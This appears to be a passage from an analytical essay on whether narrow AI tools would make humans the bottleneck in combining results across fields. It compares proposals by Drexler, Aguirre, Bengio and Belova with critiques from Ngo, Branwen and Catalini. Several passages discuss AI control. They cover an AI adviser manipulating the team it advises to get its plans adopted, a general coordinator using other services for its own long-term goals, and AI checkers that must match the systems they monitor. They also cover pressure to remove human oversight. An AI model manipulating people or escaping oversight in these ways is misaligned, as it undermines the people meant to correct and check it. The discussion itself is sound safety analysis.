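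In the main version of the simulation, the value of each choice depended on ten choices, including itself. If teams didn't use the adviser too often, it helped when an average of no more than two of those ten lay on the other side of the divide between computing and everything else. On problems with three or more on the other side, which most needed integration, its uniform advice brought little or no benefit, and heavy use did harm.

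Narrow teams gained more from the adviser than broad ones. Communities whose teams could explore only 5 choices kept a small benefit to the end. Those whose teams could explore 15 gained at first but often finished worse off than communities without an adviser, because they settled too early on similar approaches. If the burden of knowledge makes people narrower, a shared adviser could become more useful.

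The simulation also tested two other kinds of adviser. One recommended the computing choices of a team picked at random from the best tenth. This added variety, but it helped only when the computing choices were largely separate from the teams' other choices. The other looked at all of a team's existing choices and recommended the single computing change that would help that team most. It improved results on a much wider range of problems, and when teams used it sparingly, their approaches stayed at least as varied as before.

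A personalised adviser like this would be hard to build because it would have to know each team's circumstances. Teams would need to write down habits and local conditions they now take for granted. Today's chatbots probably fall between the uniform and the personalised adviser, since they can respond to the context a user remembers to give them.

Evans found some evidence of uniformity in real AI systems. Models that answer without first reasoning at length tended to produce similar ideas, while reasoning models covered a wider range. But no model suggested without prompting that an effect might not exist, which scientists did more readily. In an analysis of 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, claims of no effect became much rarer and the range of ideas shrank after ChatGPT's release. The timing alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT was the cause.

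## If AI stays narrow, do humans become the bottleneck?

If developers built only narrow AI, people would have to combine the results, which would probably slow progress in some fields. But most of the leading proposals for avoiding general AI agents let AI systems do much of the combining, and mainly restrict how freely those systems can act.

### The argument

The argument that people would become the bottleneck has four premises:

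1. The largest benefits of AI require combining results from several fields.
2. Each person can master only a small share of all fields.
3. Narrow tools produce results in each field much faster than people can.
4. No narrow system can combine results across fields.

It concludes that either the benefits stall because people can't combine the results fast enough, or somebody builds general AI.

The argument's second premise is about individuals, but a team can cover more fields than any of its members, so the argument must also assume that coordination costs prevent teams from keeping up. "Stall" is also too strong. If people are the bottleneck, progress continues at the speed they can manage, which could still be faster than today because tools do the rest of the work.

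### What the proposals restrict

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of AI systems that each do a limited task, with some coordinating others. To design a machine, for example, one service would discuss with people what they want, another would turn their wishes into technical specifications, and others would generate, simulate and score designs. People would then choose among the best. Drexler accepts that the whole collection would amount to general AI, but it would not be a single agent pursuing its own broad goals.

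In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants governments to prevent that combination, partly by capping the computing power developers can use. He calls systems that fall short of it "Tool AI", which could include a system that knows about every field but only answers questions.

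In *Engineering the future*, the essay's ninth chapter, Aguirre also recommends combining AI systems and ordinary software in ways that people can follow. No single part would be close to AGI, but the whole could be general and very capable. He expects human experts to stay at the centre of the work. He points out that nuclear physics already has physicists, so the field needs AI to provide better tools for them.

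*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and another would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system would suggest experiments, people would carry them out, and the results would feed into the next round of theories.

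A narrow AI system for choosing experiments would favour those expected to reduce uncertainty the most. Suppose a tumour depends on either protein A or protein B, with equal probability. Finding out which takes one bit of information. An experiment with a 90 percent chance of a positive result if A is responsible, and a 10 percent chance if B is, would provide 0.53 bits on average. With chances of 60 and 40 percent, it would provide only 0.03 bits. The system could recommend the first experiment, but this calculation does not show whether the tumour is worth studying.

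Bengio and colleagues think that AI specialised in one scientific domain "might be sufficient (for now)" for most research. When a problem needs broader creativity, they suggest using a powerful general system to train narrow ones. The resulting tools would be narrow, but somebody would first have to build the general system.

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose groups of small expert models coordinated by a small general-purpose model. If asked to evaluate a new drug, the coordinator might send the legal questions to one expert model and the biochemistry to another, and the two models would then reconcile their findings. Belova and colleagues argue that with enough expert models, the group could approach the breadth of AGI.

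*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) favours specialised systems that people use to solve specific problems over systems that make decisions for them.

| Proposal | What combines the results | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Services that coordinate other services | Set goals and choose between options |
| Aguirre | Experts with AI tools, helped by composite systems | Make the important decisions |
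| Bengio and colleagues | A system that turns data into theories and probabilities | Choose problems and run experiments |
| Belova and colleagues | A general-purpose coordinator and the expert models | Ask the questions and use the answers |
| *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | Mostly the user | Decide how to use each result |

The bottleneck argument is strongest against proposals that rely on users or experts to combine the output of specialist AIs. It is much weaker against Drexler's services or Belova and colleagues' expert models, because AI does most of the combining in both.

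### Some benefits need only one tool

The first premise is false for many useful tools. A traveller can use a translation program without knowing any linguistics, and a driver can follow directions from Google Maps without studying traffic. Such tools can also take little computation to develop. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4, a general model from 2023.

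But a tool that works well for one person may cause problems when millions use it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen gives the example of navigation apps, which can make traffic worse by sending many drivers down the same roads. Each driver needs only one tool, but somebody still has to consider how all the journeys across the city affect one another.

Some tasks also look narrower than they are. Aguirre points out that a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough. For example, it may encounter a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a mattress falling off a lorry.

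The premise is most plausible for projects such as new drugs and power grids, where a decision in one field changes the best decision in another. If a grid's designers add solar power, for instance, they may need different storage, transmission lines and electricity prices.

### Could people keep up?

Drexler thinks that people who coordinate specialists need little of the specialists' knowledge. For example, companies routinely run chemical plants with chemists, engineers, accountants and sales staff, and the manager does not have to be good at all four jobs.

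They are weaker evidence about narrow AI, however, because every specialist in a company also has general intelligence. A chemist who hears that the company plans to buy a cheaper ingredient may realise, without being asked, that it would make a reaction dangerous. A narrow tool would probably not notice a problem outside its task.

Standard interfaces could prevent some of these mistakes. A toxicity tool could report which kinds of compound its developers had tested it on, and other software could warn the team when a new compound was too different from those. Belova and colleagues suggest having expert models share explicit descriptions of how concepts in a field relate to one another. These methods help less when two results conflict in a way that nobody anticipated when writing the standard.

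Another solution is to train more people to work across fields. If we divide knowledge into 1,000 fields, there are about 500,000 pairs, and a large country could train someone for each pair. But there are about 166 million sets of three, roughly the number of workers in the United States. Most of those combinations are useless, so society would need far fewer people, but it is hard to know in advance which combinations will matter.

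The number of people trained to combine the tools' output would also have to keep up with it. If output doubled every year while the number of these people grew by 10 percent a year, each person would face about 20 times as much output after five years. They could manage that only if software could safely discard most of it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the scarce input is now people's capacity to check what AI produces. In its model, computing makes tasks ever cheaper to automate, but the cost of checking the results depends on human time and on how long outcomes take to appear. The paper notes that the first popular AI products were in areas where people could check results in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code.

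They worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A company may profit from using the results unchecked if others bear most of the harm. They also worry that automating junior jobs will leave fewer experts to check the work later, although they think practice on AI-generated cases could help people learn faster.

This is a theory, and its assumption that checking stays slow does not fit every field. Computers can quickly check even a very long formal proof. The assumption is more realistic for drugs, where people may have to wait years to find out whether a decision was right.

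Catalini and colleagues write about AI agents with broad abilities, not narrow tools, which weakens the idea that general AI would remove the bottleneck. A general system could combine the drug team's results, but if people insisted on checking its reasoning themselves, their time would still limit progress. General AI would remove that limit only if people trusted it, or another AI system, to do the checking too.

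### When does a combining tool stop being narrow?

Some narrow tools already do part of the integration. A search engine finds results from many fields, a translation program lets a biologist read a chemistry paper written in Japanese, and Lean's kernel checks proofs from any branch of mathematics.

Drexler uses translation to show that a system can have broad knowledge and still do a narrow job. Knowing history, psychology and engineering would help a program translate better, but it would still only turn one text into another. He also describes how software could match a task to the right tool by representing both as points in a mathematical space and finding the tools nearest to the task. One search method could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million points within milliseconds, but judging whether to believe a tool's answer is much harder than finding the tool.

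In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that limited services could do the rest. He thinks more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

Part of the difficulty is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went. He could not see how one service for understanding the ideas and another for writing about them would share that impression. People could specify what the services pass to each other, but he expects better results from systems that learn how to divide the work themselves.

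Ngo also argues that a service able to coordinate others on any new task would need a broad understanding of the world. If it pursued long-term goals, it could use the other services to achieve them, which is the kind of danger Drexler wants to avoid. Ngo anticipates that Drexler could propose splitting the coordinator's job among several limited services, and thinks the real disagreement is whether this would be competitive.

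Ngo and Drexler were both partly right. General models now translate, write software and prove theorems, which fits Ngo's expectation that services needing similar abilities would merge. But people often run these models as many agents with separate tasks, as Sumner did with 64 copies of Claude, which looks more like what Drexler described.

Whether a tool can handle results from fields its developers did not prepare it for is a better test of narrowness than whether it has a single task. "Combining results" sounds like a single task, but so does "research". Software that warns a drug team when a planned dose exceeds the toxicity limit is narrow because it applies a rule that somebody wrote. A system that weighs binding strength against toxicity is also narrow if it works only for cancer drugs. If the same system could weigh a bridge's strength against its cost, or judge which of two conflicting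 economic studies to believe, it would be general, even if all it did was write reports.

The fourth premise is therefore true, almost by definition, of a tool that combines results from all fields, but it is false for particular combinations that people understand well enough to build a tool for. Those tools would help least with new combinations of fields, where many discoveries may lie.

An AI that checks other AIs can have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues want to use their Scientist AI to block harmful actions by other AI systems, but they say it would have to be at least as capable as the system it checks. So a checker for a general agent would need broad abilities too.

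A general AI system might not need goals to relieve the bottleneck. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world to pose the gravest risks, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. If that is right, a general system that only answers questions could do so without becoming a dangerous agent.

The boundary could be hard to maintain. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could repeatedly ask such a system what an agent would do next and have other software carry out the answers. Aguirre warns that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Safety would then depend on controlling how people use the system as well as how developers build it.

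### One drug, two ways of working

Suppose the drug team's tools suggest 1,000 compounds, and the team can afford to test only one in patients. In the human-led version, a biologist, a toxicologist and a doctor study 50 of the compounds and choose the best. In the AI-led version, a general system compares all 1,000 and recommends three, with the costs, benefits and risks of each, and the team picks one.

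We can estimate how much the larger search helps. If the compounds' quality follows a bell curve, the best of 50 averages about 2.25 standard deviations better than a typical compound, and the best of 1,000 about 3.24. Neither the team nor the AI can identify the best one perfectly, so we multiply each number by the correlation between their ratings and the compounds' true quality. Because the AI considers 20 times as many compounds, it can be a noticeably worse judge of each one and still choose better on average, as long as its correlation is more than about 70 percent of the team's.

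A narrow tool could give the human-led team much of the same advantage. It could rank all 1,000 compounds by a simple formula based on binding and toxicity, and the experts could study the top 50. But they could miss a compound that scores poorly on the formula but suits a group of patients who have no other treatment.

The AI-led version would save little time. Suppose the human team needs six months to choose a compound and plan the trial, while the AI-led team needs two weeks. If laboratory work, trials and approval take another eight and a half years in both cases, the AI-led project finishes about 5 percent sooner. Choosing a better compound matters more. If one in ten compounds that enter trials succeeds, a company needs ten attempts on average to get one success. Raising the success rate to 15 percent would cut that to about seven.

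The two versions also tend to fail in different ways. A toxicologist on the human-led team might object that the toxicity tool is unreliable for this kind of compound. The AI-led team sees only a summary, and as Branwen notes, a summary may leave out the drawback people would care about most.

Drexler suggests making an AI's advice more trustworthy by scoring each plan on what it would achieve if adopted, rather than on actual results. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if adopted, and there is a 50 percent chance that the team the AI advises will adopt it. If developers train the AI to maximise actual results, it scores 5 points on average and could raise that to as much as 10 by manipulating the team into agreeing. Under Drexler's method, it scores 10 however persuasive it is. That removes a reason to manipulate the team, but it does not prevent honest mistakes. Drexler also warns that companies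 may compete to sell the most appealing advice anyway.

People would keep some control in both versions, because laws and ethics rules require human oversight of drug trials. But regulators judge whether a drug is safe and effective, not whether the company should have tested a different one, so the team would have to catch that mistake itself.

### Would competition push people out?

Even if people could combine the output of specialist AIs, companies might not want to wait for them. Branwen argues that AI agents will outcompete tools that only advise people. If a person accounts for half the time a trading firm takes to make each trade, speeding up everything else can at most double the firm's speed. He also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. And an agent can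 always do a tool's job by answering questions and taking no other action.

In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, the human role has gradually shrunk. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose between moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

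Chess and trading give quick, clear results, so it soon becomes obvious when people are making things worse. A drug company may have to wait years for results, which makes it harder to show that removing people would help. Branwen's argument that agents can do whatever tools can is also about ability, not about whether the agents' owners can trust them. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

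Chess engines and trading programs are also narrow. Competition could therefore remove people from work that involves only one field, even if no one builds general AI. The original argument leaves out this third possibility.

Ngo applies the same reasoning to whole companies. If one AI system sets strategy, another carries it out, and a chief executive can't improve on either, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The narrow systems might then merge into one that makes decisions for the company, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

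But Drexler doubts that companies or governments would have much reason to hand over their most important decisions to AI. Strategy usually depends more on the quality of decisions than on their speed, and a system that could make excellent decisions could offer people excellent options instead. He also expects senior people to want to keep their authority.

This is a good reason to think that people will keep the final say, but not that they will understand what they approve. Drexler imagines that a leader short of time could look through a list of options and make "a quick, gut choice". In that case the AI has done the integration, and the leader is trusting that every option on the list is good.

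*From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that AI could exceed human performance without being an agent, but expects the systems with the most impact to be fully autonomous because of economic pressure to reduce human oversight. If that is right, keeping people in charge of combining results would probably take laws as well as good tools.

### Is slower progress a price worth paying?

Aguirre accepts that his approach would delay cures for diseases and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worthwhile because people can still build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, but may not be able to recover from building it too soon.

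A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose rushing has a probability p of losing all the future benefits, waiting reduces that probability to q, and the delay itself loses a share d of the benefits. Waiting is better if

(1 − q)(1 − d) > 1 − p

If waiting reduced the risk from 10 percent to 2 percent, it would be worthwhile as long as the delay lost less than about 8 percent of the benefits. A ten-year delay probably loses much less than that for someone who counts benefits over many centuries, but it could lose everything for a person who has an incurable cancer today. People can therefore agree about the risks and still disagree about whether to wait.

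The calculation also assumes that waiting makes the world safer. A country that held back while others went ahead would give up some benefits and might not reduce the risk much. Ngo thinks people are generally bad at global coordination, so we should not rely on it to stop people building dangerous agents. Aguirre is more hopeful because only a few companies make the specialised chips that advanced AI requires, which would make limits easier to enforce.

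The delay would also vary between fields. In the drug example, a human-led team would finish about 5 percent later, because both teams spend most of their time on experiments and trials. In software, where agents write code much faster than anyone can read it, waiting for people to understand every decision could take far longer than the work itself.
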